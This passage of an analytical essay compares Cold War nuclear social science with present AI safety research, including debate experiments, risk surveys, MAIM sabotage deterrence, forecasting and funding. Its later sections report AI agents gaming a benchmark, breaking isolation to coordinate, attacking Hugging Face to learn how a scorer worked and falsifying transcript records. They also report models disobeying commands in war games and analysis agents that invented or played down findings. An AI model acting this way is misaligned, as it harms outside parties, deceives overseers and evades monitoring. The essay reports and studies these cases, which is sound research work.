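In 1960 the Navy began Project Michelson, its own programme of research on deterrence, at China Lake, the weapons station that also supported some of the Stanford research on 1914. William McLean, the station's technical director, had become interested in deterrence through the station's work on the Polaris submarine missile. He concluded that Americans knew little about what influenced leaders in Moscow and Beijing. That conclusion led to the project, which Lawson describes in the station's official history, *The Station Comes of Age*.

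University scholars carried out more than 50 studies, including one that compared the values of Soviet and American elites and one that analyzed how Soviet writers used the concepts of stability and deterrence. The project's director, the psychologist Thomas Milburn, tried to fit the studies into one framework, in which weapons were attempts to influence an opponent's choice between peace and war. By 1965 the project had produced about 150 reports.

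In 1963 the project's staff wrote that American policymakers had already used the results to choose among weapon systems. Lawson found no evidence for this, and no sign that the researchers had combined their studies into a tool for decision makers. He acknowledges that the relevant records may be classified. He also calls the writing "distressingly academic".

The office of the Chief of Naval Operations valued the work enough to take over as sponsor in 1965 from the office responsible for Polaris, and it continued all five studies that China Lake had recommended. Three were about Communist China, one was about European elites, and one was about Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor. But continuing the studies did not mean acting on them. McLean had asked a good question, but his job was to design weapons, and he had no say over how the United States would threaten to use them.

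### Project Camelot and the new reviewers

The collapse of Project Camelot, a US Army study of insurgency, affected researchers who studied nuclear war, although the project itself had nothing to do with nuclear war. In July 1964 the Army chose a research office at American University in Washington to run it. Hunt (2007), in *Project Camelot and Military Sponsorship of Social Science Research*, reports a planned budget of $1 million to $1.5 million a year for three or four years. This was the largest social science contract in American history at the time.

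News that the Army was funding the project caused a political uproar in Chile, and the American government cancelled it in 1965, before it had formally begun. The Harvard Crimson's *Liberating the Social Sciences* (1966) connected the affair to growing fears that politics would control scholarship. Partly in response, senators considered a bill for an independent foundation that would spend $15 million to $20 million a year on social science, but Congress never created it.

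In 1965 the government tightened its control over foreign research. On 2 August, President Johnson ruled out government sponsorship of any foreign research that the secretary of state thought "would adversely affect United States foreign relations" (Johnson 1965, *Letter to the Secretary of State on Social Science Research*). The State Department set up a council to review such projects, and the rule applied to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) as well as the Army.

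A group representing 21 agencies, created in 1964, already checked proposals for duplication, and ACDA found it useful. The new council caused more trouble because it sometimes insisted on reviewing finished reports before publication, even when it had approved the projects at the start. In one case, ACDA temporarily classified some draft papers from a university project because they might have embarrassed the United States. The university was unhappy but agreed to revisions.

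These reviews made political research slower and more cautious, but they do not explain why negotiators made so little visible use of it. ACDA reported no major problems in getting its project plans approved, and it thought its weaker projects were mostly the earlier ones.

### Were the scholars too fond of method?

In *The Scientific Strategists Follow the Economists to an Intellectual Dead End*, the political scientist Michael Desch argues that academic strategists lost influence because they cared more about logical rigour and sophisticated methods than about policy problems. He accepts that they had important effects, mostly by shaping how presidents and their advisers thought about nuclear weapons in a confrontation. Many people regard 1945 to 1961 as the golden age of their influence, and Desch places the decline after it. ACDA opened in 1961, so if he is right, its record should show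 that decline.

Some of the research may have gone unused because it was too sophisticated. ACDA's game theory reports were brilliant mathematics that no negotiator is known to have used. Project Michelson and ACDA's basic psychology research also seem to have served scholars better than officials. But most of ACDA's political research was not especially sophisticated, and Bodnar's main criticism of the early projects was that they were too broad. ACDA's staff also welcomed some highly technical work. They successfully used contractors' computer models of a nuclear exchange to judge how proposed limits would affect the military balance, and the models were useful because the staff had a specific proposal to evaluate.

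The Behavioral Sciences Division's experience also fits poorly with Desch's argument. Its psychologists turned to policy problems, as he would have wanted, but a bureau was already working on them, so choosing a practical subject did not guarantee an audience.

Seymour Deitchman, who promoted social research at the Defense Department in the 1960s, puts more of the blame on officials. His book *The Best-Laid Schemes* (1976) attributes part of the trouble to how "often unexpected results struck the preconceptions of the recipient". His evidence comes from counterinsurgency, but something similar happened at ACDA. Critics in Congress and the press objected to the Johns Hopkins study of disarmament because it pointed out flaws in the American plan. ACDA liked the study, no doubt partly because it was already losing interest in that plan. The anthropologist Kerry Fosher, who worked with the military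 forty years later, adds in a foreword to the book that the military still preferred databases, models and field guides, which it knew how to buy.

Secrecy and rivalry between agencies explain some failures, especially ACDA's inability to estimate the savings from arms control. They explain less about why the political research went unused, because most of it did not need the Pentagon's data.

More of the cases fit the explanation that no official needed the answer. The people writing international inspection rules needed a procedure, and they used the Johns Hopkins study. Columbia University's 1966 study of what inspectors could legally do in the United States was well received by lawyers, but governments had not agreed to the kind of inspection it analysed, so nobody had tested the study's value. Ury and Smoke's later study for ACDA had the advantage that two senators were already promoting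 crisis centres.

This explanation risks being circular, since any study that somebody used must have had a user. It is informative only if the user can be identified before the research begins. ACDA often could not have identified one, because it had not decided what its research was for. It spent most of its first two years of research on general and complete disarmament, which was no longer the focus of diplomacy by the end of 1963. In early 1964 it began writing a new statement of objectives, an effort that led, after "many false starts", to the creation of a committee on objectives in April 1965. Even a clear purpose would not have guaranteed that the research was used, as the economists discovered when the Vietnam War removed the problem they were working on.

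### The case for research that nobody needs yet

ACDA held that research could be worthwhile even if negotiators had no immediate use for it. Sage pointed out that arms talks moved slowly, so a subject might stay relevant for years. Nobody could predict which possible agreement would suddenly interest the Soviet Union, so the United States had to be ready for any of them. Long-range studies also improved the methods that analysts would use on later problems.

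This argument depends on the research still being usable when negotiations begin. Suppose an agency studies 20 possible agreements at $200,000 each, and governments take up only one of them in the next ten years. The agency has then spent $4 million to have one relevant study. That is cheap if the study brings a valuable treaty forward by a year, but a waste if weapons have changed so much that the negotiators have to start again. ACDA knew this was a risk, and by 1968 it saw keeping up with new weapons as the main task of its technical research.

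ACDA's tests at missile plants may have taken more than twenty years to find a use. The INF Treaty of 1987 allowed each country to keep inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants, which resembles a method ACDA had tried, but the resemblance does not show that the negotiators used the old results. Sage's defence, that a use might turn up later, can excuse almost any study. He admitted that ACDA had not found a good way to measure whether its military research was useful.

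## What does AI safety social science do today, and who uses it?

AI safety social science studies people, organisations and states to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. By late 2026 it included experiments on human judgement, surveys, strategic analysis, studies of company safety practice, and forecasting tournaments. Like ACDA's staff in the 1960s, the people who do this work find it hard to show that anyone has used it. Its clearest uses have been in a California law and in the decisions of two research funders. Forecasters also say they have influenced AI companies' safety policies, but most of their evidence is confidential.

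### What Irving and Askell asked for

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, made the best-known case for this research in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). Developers train AI systems partly on people's judgements about which answers are better. If those judgements contain systematic mistakes, a system can learn to give answers that sound right but are wrong. Irving and Askell therefore wanted experiments on how well people judge answers about subjects they don't fully understand.

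Their main example was debate, in which two AI systems defend different answers to a question and a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains by exposing the other's errors. The judge may also be able to follow arguments he could not have come up with himself. Irving and Askell hoped that honesty would be the winning strategy. But they thought debate might make good judges better and biased judges worse, and they did not know which group most people belonged to.

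AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed having people play the debaters. In one prototype, two people argued about whether a photo showed a cat or a dog. The judge could not see the photo, but each debater could reveal one pixel at the end. The honest debater usually won. But in an informal debate about theoretical computer science, the judge misunderstood the question, the honest debater did not notice, and the judge believed the dishonest debater.

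The paper ended with seven questions for social scientists, including whether some people are better judges than others, whether training helps, and whether groups do better than individuals. Irving and Askell took as their model Tetlock's forecasting research, which had identified unusually accurate amateurs called superforecasters. They thought it might also be possible to find or train "superjudges".

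When they announced the paper, Irving and Askell said that OpenAI was hiring full-time social scientists. Irving later became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems and funds research on them. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* credits the 2019 paper with inspiring eight of its problems. It also lists work that nobody has done. For example, theorists have designed a form of debate meant to defeat arguments whose flaws are too well hidden for a judge to find, but no one has tried it with human participants. A newer problem in the agenda is that people who audit an AI system for sabotage will see almost nothing but harmless work, and may stop paying attention before the rare dangerous case appears.

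The agenda is good evidence that the 2019 paper influenced what a government chose to study. It is weaker evidence that the paper was necessary, because Irving could have brought the same ideas to the institute without publishing them first.

### Can people judge an AI debate?

AI systems can now play the debaters. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 write 200 short debates on little-known scientific and technical subjects. They ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read one debate about them, and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the general subject. In a comparison experiment, people questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for one of the two statements whether or not it was true.

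| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One judge, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| One judge, asked afterwards about a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Group of judges, weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped, but single judges still finished only a little above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The experiments averaged about 100 people each, and with that many people, chance alone can move a percentage by about ten points either way. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit carried over to related claims, but that rise could easily be due to chance, according to their own statistical test. The result for groups is more encouraging, and it begins to answer one of the seven questions from 2019.

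Weaker AI systems were less reliable judges. After they read debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although the fall may be due to chance. When panels of similar judges discussed a case, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

Comparing debate with a single adviser also makes debate look better, because an adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time is easy to beat. A company would want to know whether debate works better than asking its best model. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies that made this kind of comparison. People who received extra help did no better overall than people who consulted the model freely. The researchers knew of no published test in which human judges with such help had beaten free consultation with a leading model.

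However, consulting a model freely works badly if the model is misleading. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested how accurately people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged claims. Among those with mainstream views, accuracy fell from 65.5 to 52.6 per cent when a single AI adviser disagreed with them. Participants were more accurate after the 448 debate sessions than after consulting one adviser, and those with mainstream views benefited most.

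The choice between the two methods therefore depends on how often a model misleads people. Suppose people who consult a model are right 90 per cent of the time when it is honest and 50 per cent when it is not. Suppose also that with debate they are right 80 per cent of the time in both cases. Debate then gives more correct answers only if the model misleads people more than a quarter of the time. Debate might still be worth using when deception is rarer than that, if a single undetected lie could do great damage.

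Another approach is to ask people only about cases in which a model's confidence is low. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), ten groups averaging 72 people checked 611 answers on which the model's confidence was 75 per cent or lower. Each group received a different kind of AI help. This approach saves human effort, but nobody checks the wrong answers on which the model's confidence is high.

Debate has begun to influence how researchers train AI systems. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which training with debate reduced reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing the task properly. In another experiment, the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. These are still research results, and no law, company safety policy or agreement between states is known to be based on them, so apart from AISI's agenda the debate experiments fail the second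 test of influence.

### What experts and the public expect

Surveys of AI risk are much cheaper than debate experiments and much more common. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the group answered, and then answer again. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. They expected dangerous capabilities to be among the sources of the most severe harm over the next five years.

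The largest continuing survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. It is run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports what the panel said in May and June 2026 about the chance that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 per cent among experts, 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among the public. The public was therefore less worried than the experts on this question, although it had been more worried than experts in the Oregon research on nuclear power.

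The panel also considered a catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of the people alive within five years. These are the median experts' estimates of the chance that AI would cause one:

| By the end of | If AI progress is slow until 2030 | If AI progress is rapid until 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The table shows that experts think faster progress is more dangerous. Both optimists and pessimists said this was because rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. The table can't show that they are right, since nobody has observed such a catastrophe under either faster or slower progress.

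*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that the wording of a question, the choice of experts and any number mentioned beforehand can all affect the answers. When the Forecasting Research Institute reworded a question about existential risk in a 2023 survey, people gave different estimates. Asking the same panel repeatedly helps to separate real changes of mind from noise, but it doesn't remove a bias that every round shares. Smaller surveys have a worse problem with selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 answered questions before and after it. People who choose to attend a talk about AI risk may respond to arguments about it differently from people who don't.

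The survey could not have influenced one government decision that closely followed it. The median expert on the panel saw a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed and before the institute had published the answers, the American government ordered the suspension of foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order would not have counted as the restriction the experts were asked about either, because Anthropic had already released the models.

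Surveys are more likely to have conceptual use, by giving officials a sense of what experts consider normal to worry about.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known recent idea about AI competition between states came from three people who are not social scientists by profession: Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), considers what would happen if a country tried to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The country could lose control of it, which would endanger every other country, or keep control and be able to dominate its rivals. The rivals would therefore have reason to disable the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the prospect of sabotage will discourage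 states from racing, and call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

The argument depends on how likely a state thinks its rival's project is to succeed, and how likely an attack is to stop it. Suppose the state would lose 100 units if the rival succeeded. Attacking the project would carry an expected loss of 20 units, because it might start a war, and would have an even chance of stopping the project. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the state believes the project would otherwise have more than a 40 per cent chance of success. If the rival protects its computers so well that an attack works only one time in four, the threshold rises to 80 per cent. A state that can't see how far its rival has got might therefore hesitate until it was too late, or attack a project that was going to fail.

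*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a serious alternative to a race and predicts that it would slow both sides without permanently stopping progress. But it warns that deterrence could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, a missile strike would be the only remaining threat, which would make the situation dangerously unstable.

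*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites several other critics. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examined what would have to change for MAIM to meet the conditions for deterrence. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND studied the risks of preventive attack. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney concluded that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work. The proposal's claim that states would consider sabotage is more convincing than its claim that their threats would keep the peace, because keeping the peace this way requires both sides to agree on how much progress is too much and to know when either has reached it.

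MAIM's influence would be hard to trace even if a government had adopted it, because a state that planned to sabotage a rival's laboratory would keep the plan secret. Such a plan would not prove that anyone had read the proposal, since states sabotaged one another's weapons programmes long before MAIM was proposed in 2025. A public warning that gave the same reasons and set the same red lines would be better evidence. Critics dispute whether the idea lowers the risk of war, which is the fourth test.

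### Safety practice inside the companies

Researchers who study how AI companies handle danger depend heavily on what the companies choose to disclose. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) averages the scores that three outside assessments gave to five leading developers, and the averages range from 17 to 51 per cent. Such scores can show that a company has promised very little, but they are a poor guide to whether its staff keep the promises when a release is late. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) addresses this gap by arguing that outsiders should rigorously assess safety and security practices.

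Incidents are even harder to study than policies. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Britain has no effective system for reporting AI incidents. AISI can't force a company to disclose information, change a model or delay its release. If a company refuses to let the institute test a model before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. Voluntary reports can also mislead researchers, because a company that reports all 20 of its incidents will look worse than one that reports only five of its 50.

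California now requires some of this disclosure under SB 53, which is the best candidate for a law that made direct use of policy research. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter AI safety bill and asked a group of academics for advice. The group's leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar and political scientist. In its final report, published in June 2025, the group drew lessons from the history of other industries, including tobacco, and recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law contains versions of all three measures, and his office said it built on the report.

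The report passes the first two tests, because it came before the law, and the governor's office connected the two. It is less clear whether it passes the third. The bill that Newsom had vetoed already included whistleblower protection and incident reporting, so the academics did not supply those ideas. They probably helped make a narrower version acceptable to him. It is too early to say whether the law has made AI safer.

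### Forecasting tournaments and their customers

The tournament that Tetlock helped start in 2022 put 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change to 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers are now known. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. Superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July that year.

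Across all the subjects, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change. Combining their forecasts improved accuracy considerably. But people with good records on these short-term questions did not lean towards any particular view of the long-term risks, so a government can't yet use the scores to decide whose estimate of human extinction to believe. Tetlock had earlier met the same difficulty with forecasts of nuclear war.

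Forecasts about a specific danger may be easier to use. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. These figures imply ten-year risks of about 3 per cent and 14 per cent. The numbers are uncertain, but a company can test for the abilities and decide in advance what safeguards it will add when a model has them.

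People disagree about whether companies have done this because of the forecasts. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, who try to direct charity to where it does the most good, argued that funders should stop supporting forecasting because it had not delivered the benefits they hoped for. It said that forecasting receives tens of millions of dollars a year, and estimated that people had spent thousands of working years on it. The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that the institute had informed decisions about leading AI companies' safety policies and had advised senior American security officials, but that he could not share most of the details. He also admitted that the impact of forecasting was "far from the dream" he had long had for it.

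His best public example is a charity, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The 2022 forecasters had predicted that AI systems would soon get nearly perfect scores on most existing tests, which helped persuade the charity to invite proposals for better ones. Its public announcement cites the tournament. The example passes the first two tests of influence and may pass the third in part, since the institute claims only to have partially inspired the decision. However, Open Philanthropy also pays for the institute's work. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* (2025) records two grants worth $10.08 million over three years. A sponsor already interested in forecasting is much easier to persuade than a company that would have to delay a product.

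The companies' published policies offer limited support for his larger claim. *Powerful Predictions* found that one company promised to improve its forecasts "so that they can be relied upon for risk judgments". Google DeepMind's policy did not appear to include forecasting explicitly, and OpenAI's mentioned it only in passing. A company could still have used the institute's estimates to choose its safeguards without saying so. One reader of the exchange thought the companies would probably have behaved the same way without the institute. Outsiders cannot settle the point while the evidence is confidential. The institute has shown its case studies mainly to its funders, who can judge them but have already decided to pay for the work.

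### Who pays

The largest public fund that supports this research also supports a lot of mathematics and computer science. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced £27 million for its Alignment Project, or about £450,000 per project. Other governments, charities and AI companies contributed, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, about a fifth of the total. More than 800 applicants competed for the money.

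AISI has not published the share that went to social science. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, a listing for applicants, gives 11 priority areas, two of which are social sciences (cognitive science, and economics with game theory). If AISI had divided the money equally between areas, those two would have received about £4.9 million, but there is no evidence that it did. One grant went to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who are studying how rules, incentives and information could help people control AI systems, and whether designers should make a system forget some of what it learns about its users. Their subject is close to the one Aumann and Maschler studied for ACDA, and their work runs the same risk of contributing more to economics than to policy.

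Other programmes mix disciplines in the same way:

- The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, so at most £4 million, for protecting infrastructure and social systems from AI-related risks.
- CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs government-funded projects that include work by psychologists on false information.
- The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from an industry body, includes a comparison of how well people handle cybersecurity with and without AI tools.

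Forecasting is the only one of the five lines of work whose published funding clearly went to social science. Besides the $10.08 million, Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records $1.071 million over two years for the expert panel. The grants total about $3.9 million a year while both are running. This funding may help explain why forecasters have more public results than researchers who study safety inside companies.

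Government support has been less predictable. When the UK government announced the first Alignment Project grants in February 2026, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, officials expected to open a second round that summer. The UK AI Security Institute now considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026, according to its page *The Alignment Project*, but expects to offer other academic grants.

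## Where does the nuclear comparison hold for AI, and where does it fail?

The nuclear record is a good guide to AI safety research where results depended on officials, rivalry and trust, which have changed little. The comparison fails on how much researchers can find out, because nobody could observe a nuclear war or experiment on the Soviet leadership, whereas researchers can read what an AI system wrote while it was misbehaving and test similar systems thousands of times. But AI also changes faster than governments usually act, and private companies hold most of the evidence, and both differences reduce this advantage.

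### An attack that left a written record

In July 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reconstructs it from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and written reasoning.

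ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs are impossible to break into in the required way. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. They soon worked out the required answers, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its answer improperly. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

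OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had. Hundreds of them attacked another company because they were wrong about how OpenAI would judge their work. Jervis had to infer this kind of misperception from the papers and memoirs of leaders who often wrote to justify themselves. The agents' reasoning may be more candid than those sources, because the agents tried to disguise their actions but made little effort to disguise their reasoning.

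Of 533 agents that were using the message board before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in, although their reasoning shows that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task. However, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the total, and the 90 per cent figure does not show how likely such an agent is to attack a company. Nearly all of the 533 agents were also copies of one model reading the same messages, so their decisions were not independent, and for some purposes they are closer to one observation than to 533.

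Researchers can now ask which conditions led AI agents to cooperate in an attack, change one of those conditions, and see whether the behaviour disappears. Tetlock's committee had no comparable method in 1984, when its members realised that they could not measure how close nuclear war was. The ability to run such experiments should considerably raise expectations for research on how AI systems go wrong.

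### Why small failures may not predict a large one

It gives much less reason to expect better predictions of a catastrophe. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last. The nuclear age had warnings too, such as the bombs that fell on North Carolina in 1961. They revealed particular faults, but nobody could use them to calculate the probability of war.

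Suppose AI companies record 3,000 small incidents and no catastrophe. If each incident independently has the same chance of becoming a catastrophe, the companies can be about 95 per cent confident that this chance is below 1 in 1,000. But if wider use of AI then leads to 30,000 more incidents, a chance just below 1 in 1,000 would still mean about 30 catastrophes. Iklé made a similar point about nuclear accidents in 1958, when the military was about to handle many more weapons.

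The chance is also unlikely to stay the same. A more capable agent can do more damage with the same bad plan. Developers correct the failures they notice, so the remaining failures are increasingly ones they missed. Agents may also conceal some failures. About 7 per cent of the transcripts in the METR inquiry contained records agents had falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they acknowledge that skilful tampering might leave no trace in a transcript.

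A catastrophe might also have different causes. The agents in July were trying to pass a test, and they stopped pursuing Hugging Face partly because they found little there about the scorer. An AI system that tried to gain lasting control over people would have to persist for much longer and overcome much more resistance. METR's inquiry did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. Small incidents can reveal a way that disaster could happen, as the shooting down of the U-2 did in 1962, but the absence of such incidents is weak evidence that disaster can't happen.

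### Testing AI, and using AI to study it

Social scientists at RAND once needed almost a month of their players' time for a single crisis game. Researchers can now run such games with AI systems as often as they can afford. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites a 2025 study of 12 models in which some disobeyed their supervisors' commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes. Models that reasoned better were not reliably safer. When researchers use these games to study how an AI adviser might behave, the AI is the actual subject of the experiment rather than a stand-in for a president.

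An AI treaty would be harder to verify than a missile treaty, even though AI is much easier to experiment on, because an experiment only shows how a system behaved under the conditions of the test. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this limit with the INF Treaty, whose inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No instrument can yet satisfy most experts that an AI system will not behave dangerously.

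AI can also do some of the research. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and far more material than three people could read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's models. The agents produced more than a thousand pages, and the inquiry would have been impossible in six days without them.

The analysis was often unreliable. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An attacker had submitted malicious code under an innocent description, and the agent that summarised the case did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to check, it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since the other attackers had approved of it.

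GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5 per cent of the agents. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they could not rule this out. It would be safer to have a model from another company repeat part of the work, and to have people check a random sample of both models' results.

Direct testing should raise expectations more than any other difference between the two fields, but mostly for research on AI systems themselves. Much of the other work concerns people. An AI can analyse a survey in minutes, but it can't make a ministry change its procedures any sooner, and it still takes time to see whether the change works.

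### Research by invitation

The METR inquiry depended on OpenAI's cooperation, which was generous in some ways. The company first planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice when they found gaps in the data. Nine of its researchers spoke to them in some depth. ACDA, by contrast, once waited more than two years for information from the Pentagon, even though it was a government agency with a legal mandate.

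OpenAI also chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May, as well as a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. It could remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty. The investigators say they marked any important redaction. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

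The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, before the inquiry, METR had said a full investigation should trace the behaviour to its origins in training and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. The agreement with OpenAI excluded both subjects. Outsiders therefore learned much more about what the agents did than about why OpenAI had produced agents that would do it.

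Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They are unusually open about this subtler pressure, admitting that it affected some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board, by law if companies would not agree.

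Cold War experts were dependent in the same way. RAND had contracts with the Air Force, and Wilson found that some arms control experts had contracts with weapons makers. RAND could still give the Air Force bad news about its bomber bases, partly because the Air Force wanted a force that would survive. An AI company may want to know why its agents misbehave but still have good commercial reasons to keep the answer private. This should lower expectations of social science, especially of research on the companies' own conduct, until laws give investigators a right to the evidence.

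### Companies as decision-makers

During the Cold War, a few governments made nearly all the decisions that could start or prevent a nuclear war. Private companies now decide which AI systems to build, how to test them and when to release them. This makes some research easier to use, because a researcher who finds a flaw in a testing procedure may need to persuade only one safety team. Kennedy's locks on nuclear weapons required an order from the president, money from Congress and the cooperation of reluctant armed services. After the July attack, OpenAI deactivated the main model involved and restricted access to it without needing a treaty or a vote in Congress.

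The same freedom lets companies ignore research. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) complain that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over the decision about how much risk the public should bear. They contrast this with Chauncey Starr, the engineer whose work on accepted risks prompted the Oregon psychologists' research. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, but he thought that in a democracy technologists should only measure risk. Khlaaf and West are right that the choice is political, but they make nuclear-era decisions sound more democratic than they were, since the Air Force decided in secret how tightly to control its missile codes.

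Competition among AI companies makes agreement harder than it was between two superpowers. A company that delays a release for safety may lose customers to a rival that does not. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a 2022 mathematical model that combined theories of arms races and patent competition. The model suggests that races between closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and that better safety measures can even increase the danger because developers respond by releasing less mature systems sooner.

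AI has more decision-makers than nuclear weapons did, so we should expect more from narrow improvements inside a company and less from measures that work only if every leading developer adopts them.

### Findings that age in months

Nuclear forces changed over years, so RAND's study of bomber bases was still useful when the planned bombers arrived. AI is changing faster: in November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it.

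At that rate, the length grows about tenfold in a year. The locks, the hotline and the risk reduction centres each took roughly four to six years from first proposal to adoption. Extending the trend for four years gives a ten-thousandfold increase. That is too far ahead to trust the extrapolation, but even a much slower trend would change the systems completely while officials were still discussing a proposal.

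AI researchers can also lose access to the model they are studying, whereas historians can still reread the Kaiser's notes from 1914. By the time METR's investigators reached OpenAI, about two weeks after the attack, they were not allowed to question the model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the attackers. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant that nobody outside the company could repeat the experiment on the same model.

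AI's rapid progress most limits what to expect from studies whose conclusions depend on what current models can do. ACDA's economists lost their audience when the Vietnam War reversed the trend in defence spending, and AI researchers face changes of that size much more often. Research on human judgement or on how organisations hide accidents should stay useful longer, because people and organisations change slowly. Researchers can also tie proposals to measurements instead of dates, for example by recommending a safeguard that applies once a model passes a given test.

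Rapid change can also help a proposal, because alarming events happen more often, but a government can use only proposals that are ready when one happens. A study designed after an incident may describe models that companies have already replaced.

### Which nuclear ideas are worth borrowing?

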